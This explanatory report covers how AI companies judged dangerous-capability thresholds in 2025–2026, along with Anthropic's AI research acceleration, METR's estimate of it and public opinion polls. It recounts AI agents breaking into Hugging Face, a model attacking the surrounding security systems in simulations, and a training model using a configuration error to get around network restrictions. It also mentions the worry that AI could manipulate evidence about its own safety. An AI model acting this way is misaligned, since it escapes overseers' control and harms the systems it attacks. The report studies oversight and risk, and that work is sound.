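On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

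The announcement came less than a month after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the threshold and the attack as reasons for slowing down, so the responses to the two are hard to separate. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

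OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much more direct evidence than companies had offered for the biology thresholds, because nobody had to infer the ability to hack from a written exam. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system. Someone still had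 to decide whether these results amounted to "many" critical systems.

At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it did not refuse them all, OpenAI also used classifiers and monitoring. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

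OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra was at that level, some of the work on it didn't meet this requirement and had to stop. By September, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release.

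Later that month, a different part of its defences failed. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20 a research model in training used a configuration error to get around the network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

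OpenAI kept building stronger hacking tools after reaching the Critical threshold. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. OpenAI reported the serious Linux flaws to the software's maintainers and proposed fixes. Finding and reporting flaws this way is a reasonable argument for letting defenders use such a model, though the argument depends on keeping everyone else from using it.

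Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has reported warning thresholds separately from danger thresholds over several generations of models. Its "Cyber Uplift Level 1" threshold concerns significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company set this threshold by working with experts to estimate what each step of several real attacks had cost, then considering how much AI might reduce those costs.

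By November 2025, a Google model, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, had crossed the alert threshold but not the critical level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the test as eight challenges covering four skills: scouting a target, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

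Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30, seems to have come closer. The main finding of Google DeepMind's October safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, was that the company couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. This is a weaker statement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because a model can approach a threshold for a long time without reaching it. Thezvi found some of the scores impossible to interpret, so an outsider would struggle to say how close the model was.

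The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave Argon only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a general release about two weeks later, with improved protection against misuse. Two weeks is enough time to fix problems that early users find, but not to build a new security system if the first one proved inadequate.

### Why couldn't they rule it out?

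Most of these companies' tests are easier than the dangerous task, so they can rule the danger out only while models fail them.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model can guide a novice, and that any model with this ability would pass the written test. These figures are invented. If only 5 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to

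0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69 percent

A few years later, models have improved and 90 percent of harmless ones pass. Now a pass raises the chance only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 11 percent

The developer has learned almost nothing. A failure would still be reassuring, but models have stopped failing.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for flaws that people have already found. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. The new test gave evidence of the danger, rather than just failing to rule it out as ExploitBench had.

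Such evidence takes time to collect, and Anthropic found that judging a model takes longer as it gets closer to a threshold. A company with safeguards ready can use them at once and finish the study later. This is sensible if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. It also suits the company, which would otherwise have to delay the product. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

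Precautionary announcements have the disadvantage that they don't establish when a capability arrived. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear sign that models from mid-2025 helped novices do the work. The models covered by the biology announcements of May and July 2025 may therefore not have crossed the threshold yet. The trial was too small to settle this, and its results came out in February 2026, long after both companies had to decide. If they had waited for the results, they would have released their models without the safeguards.

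### Did the thresholds come early?

The companies gave some notice but no dates, so nobody can score their statements as early or late. Anthropic expected models to come near its threshold "soon". In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. In December 2025, it announced that it was planning as if each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

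They show roughly how long the companies had between publicly recognizing that a threshold was near and acting as if a model had reached it.

| Danger threshold | Public notice | Reached, or treated as reached | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | February 2026 | 2 months |
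| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 25 days |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | November 2025 or earlier | Not declared reached by October 2026 | At least 11 months |

Google DeepMind, the company that set a separate warning threshold, had the longest warning. This may be partly because its danger threshold is harder to reach, or because it is slower to declare one reached. OpenAI's announcement in August gave almost no warning of Critical, since Astra already existed and may already have been over the threshold. OpenAI had treated a model as High six months earlier, which could have served as a warning, but it had still not extended its monitoring to every training run that used tools.

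Outside forecasts give a better basis for saying that OpenAI's biology threshold was reached early. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analyzed generally thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its biology rating to High in 2025. But they were forecasting OpenAI's decision, and the company raised the rating without proof that the model could do what the threshold described.

### Do thresholds weaken as models get close?

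Critics have made this charge mainly against Anthropic. In May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, the company dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't quietly lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic considered the change minor. Insiders are hard to defend against, so the original requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic could have discovered that at any time in the previous year and a half.

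*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the day Opus 4 was released, described another broken promise. In 2023, Anthropic committed to define its next safety level, ASL-4, before training a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that wording when it revised the policy in October 2024. By the time it released Opus 4, it had at least described some of the capabilities that would require ASL-4, and had concluded that the model didn't have them.

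The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that the tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

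The argument about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice. Nathan Calvin of the AI advocacy group Encode counts the new policy among the reasons to distrust the company because, in thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Calvin also criticizes a separate compliance document for having no binding rules about how Anthropic uses models internally.

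Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including delaying its Mythos models and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Thezvi agrees that they had. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking in 2025. The Mythos delay therefore suggests that a company can hold back a dangerous model without having promised to, though outsiders can't count on it doing so again.

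Version 3.0 also added goals with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. The target was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting it on October 6. Dated goals are easier to check than a promise to have adequate safeguards, although Anthropic did the checking itself. The goals also include no rule for what happens to a model if a safeguard is late.

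OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its framework. The April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say so publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Karnofsky warned that developers in a close race could all use such a clause, though these conditions make it harder to abuse.

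In August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI promised to change the framework again. This time it planned to add requirements, such as monitoring during training and stronger evidence that models behave as intended (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. But OpenAI says only that its safety advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear when the group has to be involved.

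Vague wording is common across the industry. The survey *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They accept that flexibility may be practical when the science is uncertain. Still, unless companies explain each change publicly, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

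The law may make this worse. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A regulator could reduce that incentive by setting minimum requirements for every framework.

The companies have sometimes been stricter than their written policies required. OpenAI paused important training runs twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed Mythos even though no hacking threshold required it to. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models had escaped their restrictions, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would have paused because of a test result alone.

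## How did Anthropic come to declare its AI research threshold met?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Most other thresholds that AI companies have reached concern what a model can do, such as helping a novice with a weapon or breaking into a protected system. This one can also be met if AI improves fast enough. To judge that, people have to measure how fast AI is improving, choose an earlier rate to compare it with, and decide how much of the difference AI caused.

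If AI speeds up AI research, models will also reach every other threshold sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites this as one reason for singling out AI research, since all the other threats on its list could then develop very quickly.

### What counts as crossing it

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. The threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it expects AI to be strongest and progress to be easier to judge. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

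1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

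Doubling the rate means making two years of progress, at the previous rate, in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to meet the threshold, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do, but even if that was correct, the company hadn't necessarily met the threshold.

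Progress would probably double well before models could replace every researcher, so doubled progress works as a warning threshold for full replacement. But Anthropic plans the same safeguards for both. It wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but the July version has none.

### What Anthropic planned to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. It had dropped its pledge to pause in February, as Semafor reported. The July policy lists these plans instead:

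- finish well-funded "moonshot" projects that look for unconventional ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or by AI systems
- assess Claude's behavior systematically, partly by studying its internal workings and by testing whether the company's own audits can catch problems
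- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined
- publish risk reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Some of this work was well advanced by November. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April, though launching them is much easier than finishing them. In October, it reported meeting the goal for finding jailbreaks.

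The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require roughly "SL4" security, a level defined by RAND that should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. The developer should also have protections against its own insiders, including its chief executive. And it should check whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, because by then they may be doing much of the research that produces that evidence.

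Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations alone. It could therefore carry out all its own plans and still be unable to show that its models are safe from theft by a hostile government.

### From "not yet" to "imminently"

Months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way the questions were framed, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up.

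In its next public report, in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

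Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

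No one can measure a speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording may have been accurate but misleading. Anthropic had a reason to report which side of the threshold it was on, because its policy depended on that. But readers needed to know how close it was, and Anthropic could have shown this by reporting a range.

In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down, while METR's staff were working inside his company, Anthropic. Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

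The next public warnings came in documents for investors. Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on October 26 and amended the filing on November 2, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of such a filing, so the company has a stronger reason to be frank there than in a voluntary policy.

In the amended filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, the warning was about future models. Anthropic hadn't found that any current model met the threshold, and was still evaluating the data. It admitted that it hadn't always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and might not in the future. It also warned that models might improve faster than it could develop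 and test safeguards for them.

The filing also gave investors a reason to want the acceleration. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Thezvi also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

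### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three days after the amended filing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

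The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve of roughly this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Fitting the curve to many models and benchmarks at once gives every model a value of C, even if the models weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. When models score near the maximum on an easy benchmark, researchers can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

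METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also used other evidence to reach its overall conclusion. Most of the staff who worked on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3, and some of their colleagues disagreed.

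The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says he thinks these models rule out the view that there was a jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace, though he acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could argue for it.

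### How much of it was due to AI?

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration hadn't come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, but considered this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had credited people, not AI, for the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview.

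If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before with the other causes alone and 1.8 times as fast with AI alone, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess would satisfy this even if the true share were well below 80 percent.

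Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In its earlier trial, experienced programmers in 2025 believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Even if people do their own tasks 12 times as fast, progress will speed up by less if they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

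AI was mostly helping people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

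Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is a good one, but withholding the details protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary for safety. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

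### The case for 1.4

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, puts the speed-up at a factor of only about 1.4. METR also got 1.4 in one version of its analysis that included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. A speed-up of that size would be important but less than a doubling.

Much of the disagreement about whether the pace of improvement has doubled depends on the baseline, so people can agree on how fast models are improving now and still disagree about the doubling. If Anthropic's index is now rising by 19 points a year, the speed-up is 1.9 times with a baseline of 10 points a year and 1.4 times with a baseline of 13.6.

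Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend might be the better guide to real capability. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high, including Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 and the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, since progress on less clearly defined work might not have sped up as much.

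METR's estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The baseline period might also include some help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the pace without it would have been slower and the true speed-up larger.

The wording of Anthropic's policy partly supports Ord's side. The company has to compare the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI. If the years before October 2025 were unusually slow, doubling that pace isn't enough. It's also unclear whether "AI progress" in the policy means Anthropic's progress or the whole industry's, and METR's two figures fall on different sides of what most people would call "about double".

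However, the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it has observed. Someone could accept 1.4 as the best estimate for the past year and still expect the pace to double soon, particularly if AI is doing more of the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the 1.9 figure, though 1.9 is an estimate and much of its interval is below 2.

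### Had the July models already crossed it?

On the same day, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" by then.

The two conclusions are consistent, because crossing a warning threshold in July would have meant only that the time to prepare had begun. If METR is right, Anthropic publicly declared the threshold met almost four months late. At double the old rate of progress, AI improves as much in four months as it used to in eight.

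METR only called this plausible, and Anthropic's private estimate in August 2026 was just under the threshold of 2. Anthropic couldn't be sure it had crossed the threshold, but it makes sense to act on a warning threshold before being sure. Anthropic had done that with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but it didn't apply the same standard to its research threshold in August 2026.

### A threshold met by models that didn't exist yet

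Anthropic declared the threshold met in the November 10 filing, based on the models it expected to have. Zinner's article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* covered the declaration. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold.

Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects. Acting on an expectation is also sensible, since work on the slowest safeguards needs to start before the models arrive. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold had not yet been met.

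The difference also affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires a full one when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold, so declaring the threshold met because of future models doesn't trigger the mandatory review for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can still arrange a review voluntarily, as it did with METR, but it would be good to require one when Anthropic expects a crossing.

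When the review applies, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly unredacted report, have 30 days to comment, and publish their views on the company's reasoning and its redactions. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analyzed.

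### What Anthropic did next

Amodei published another essay on November 30. Anthropic's response to the acceleration eventually included a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

The policy didn't require any delay, so in this respect Anthropic did more than it had promised. Under its earlier policy, the company would have had to pause until its safeguards were good enough, whereas a delay of fixed length ends whether or not they are ready.

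Critics call Anthropic's measures unverifiable. Outsiders don't know when a training run would otherwise have started, so they can't tell whether Anthropic delayed it by six weeks or needed the time anyway for chips or data. Anthropic could address this by giving an evaluator its training schedule before the delay begins and letting the evaluator publish whether the company kept to it. The evaluators it has agreed to admit would be well suited to this.

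Even a genuine six-week delay might set progress back by less than six weeks. At double the old pace, stopping all research for six weeks would forgo as much progress as 12 weeks used to bring. But if researchers and their AI systems keep looking for better training methods during the delay, they may recover some of the lost time once the run starts. The delay would help most if staff used it to finish the safeguards, which would reduce the risk even if the next model arrived almost on schedule.

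### Why did it take so long to notice?

The speed of AI progress is harder to monitor than a model's ability to do a task. Researchers can test for a dangerous skill in a few days, but to see that progress has sped up, they need results from several models over many months. Their estimate of the pace also averages those months together, so it is too low whenever the pace is still rising.

Suppose progress speeds up steadily over a year, from the old pace to three times that pace. The average for those 12 months is double the old pace, so a company that relies on the average would declare the threshold met only at the end of the year, six months after the pace itself had doubled.

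A company can reduce this delay by watching signs that change sooner, such as how much research AI completes without help, or the scores of models still in training. Those signs are less reliable, and Anthropic's staff surveys show how misleading some of them can be. A company could sensibly start preparing when the early signs appear, then use the measured speed to confirm that the preparation was necessary. Anthropic's single threshold combined the two, so the company spent August explaining why it was slightly below 2 when it might have announced a warning.

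Anthropic also decided for itself when it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on each risk report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as that officer. He and Amodei therefore had to judge whether their own company had met a threshold that could cost it money, in the weeks before it sold shares to the public.

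Anthropic tells its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors, about the decision afterwards. It needs their approval only if its justification depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. The trust also approves the outside reviewers and can demand a review. But thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

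METR had no power to declare the threshold met, but it may have influenced the decision. Anthropic warned that the threshold was near before METR published, so it hadn't simply waited for the report. But it had been giving METR data for 11 weeks and knew an outside estimate was coming. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later.

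### Was it earlier than forecasters expected?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when Anthropic would declare this threshold met. Forecasters who had views about the speed-up itself mostly expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR explained that a large one would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on computing power. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered extreme, had AI-driven acceleration arriving about five months later than METR's figure implies.

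If the pace has doubled, it did so earlier than these forecasters expected. Thezvi wasn't surprised, and points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for some time. Many people had discounted those claims because the companies benefit from making them, which was reasonable when no outsider had seen the data. But the low end of METR's interval for its overall judgment is about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. If Ord's 1.4 is correct, Greenblatt was nearly right.

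## How have expectations of AI changed as milestones were passed?

Within a week of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, several forecasters moved their dates for fully automated AI research earlier by a year or more. Most people's expectations change more slowly. In each survey since 2016, AI researchers have expected human-level AI sooner than in the one before. The American public became much more worried about AI in 2023 and has hardly changed on average since.

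### When the public expects human-level AI

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *Executive summary* of the results, the median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061.

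In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe doubt that different definitions explain this gap of more than 30 years, because the gap was so large and because a 2017 pilot that gave other Americans the researchers' definition got similar answers. But an answer of 54 percent may not mean much, because Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea.

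Respondents in later polls also gave early dates for human-level AI, though the results were inconsistent. In one poll by Public First, a polling company, respondents on average expected it between 2023 and 2029. In another Public First poll, only 55 percent of Americans expected it by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56 percent a year earlier.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports results from AIMS, a repeated survey run by the Sentience Institute, a research organization. In the 2023 survey, the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years. Those two years ended in 2025 without general agreement that it had arrived. Respondents may have meant something fairly modest by the term, or may never have thought about it before being asked.

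### How worried the public is

Pew Research Center has the longest series on worry. Since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
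|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread. Models have improved greatly since then, but the overall figure has stayed within two points. Concern among liberal Democrats, however, rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Both groups saw the same products, so politics probably had more to do with the split than any AI milestone did.

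Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI kept rising among people under 30 after it had levelled off among older people. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, 55 percent of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group was.

The survey question is about AI in daily life, so people worried about losing a job give the same answer as people worried about extinction. The share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

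Other pollsters have found no steady rise in worry since 2023 either. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, and was still 31 percent in 2025. In YouGov polls, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI might end the human race, compared with 43 percent in mid-2025.

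All these polls came before OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says fears of catastrophe may have entered public consciousness in the two months after that disclosure. Pew's next survey should show whether they did.

### What the public thinks AI can do now

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 49 percent use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that a majority think AI is advancing too quickly.

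Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily tell someone what the best models can do. An article in Time argued in January 2025 that progress had become invisible to most people. In June 2023, the best model barely beat random guessing on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 a model had outscored human experts. Few chatbot users ask graduate-level science questions, so most wouldn't notice this improvement, though they would notice if a chatbot couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". When OpenAI announced its much improved o3 model in December 2024, many news sites ignored it, and several were running stories about AI slowing down.

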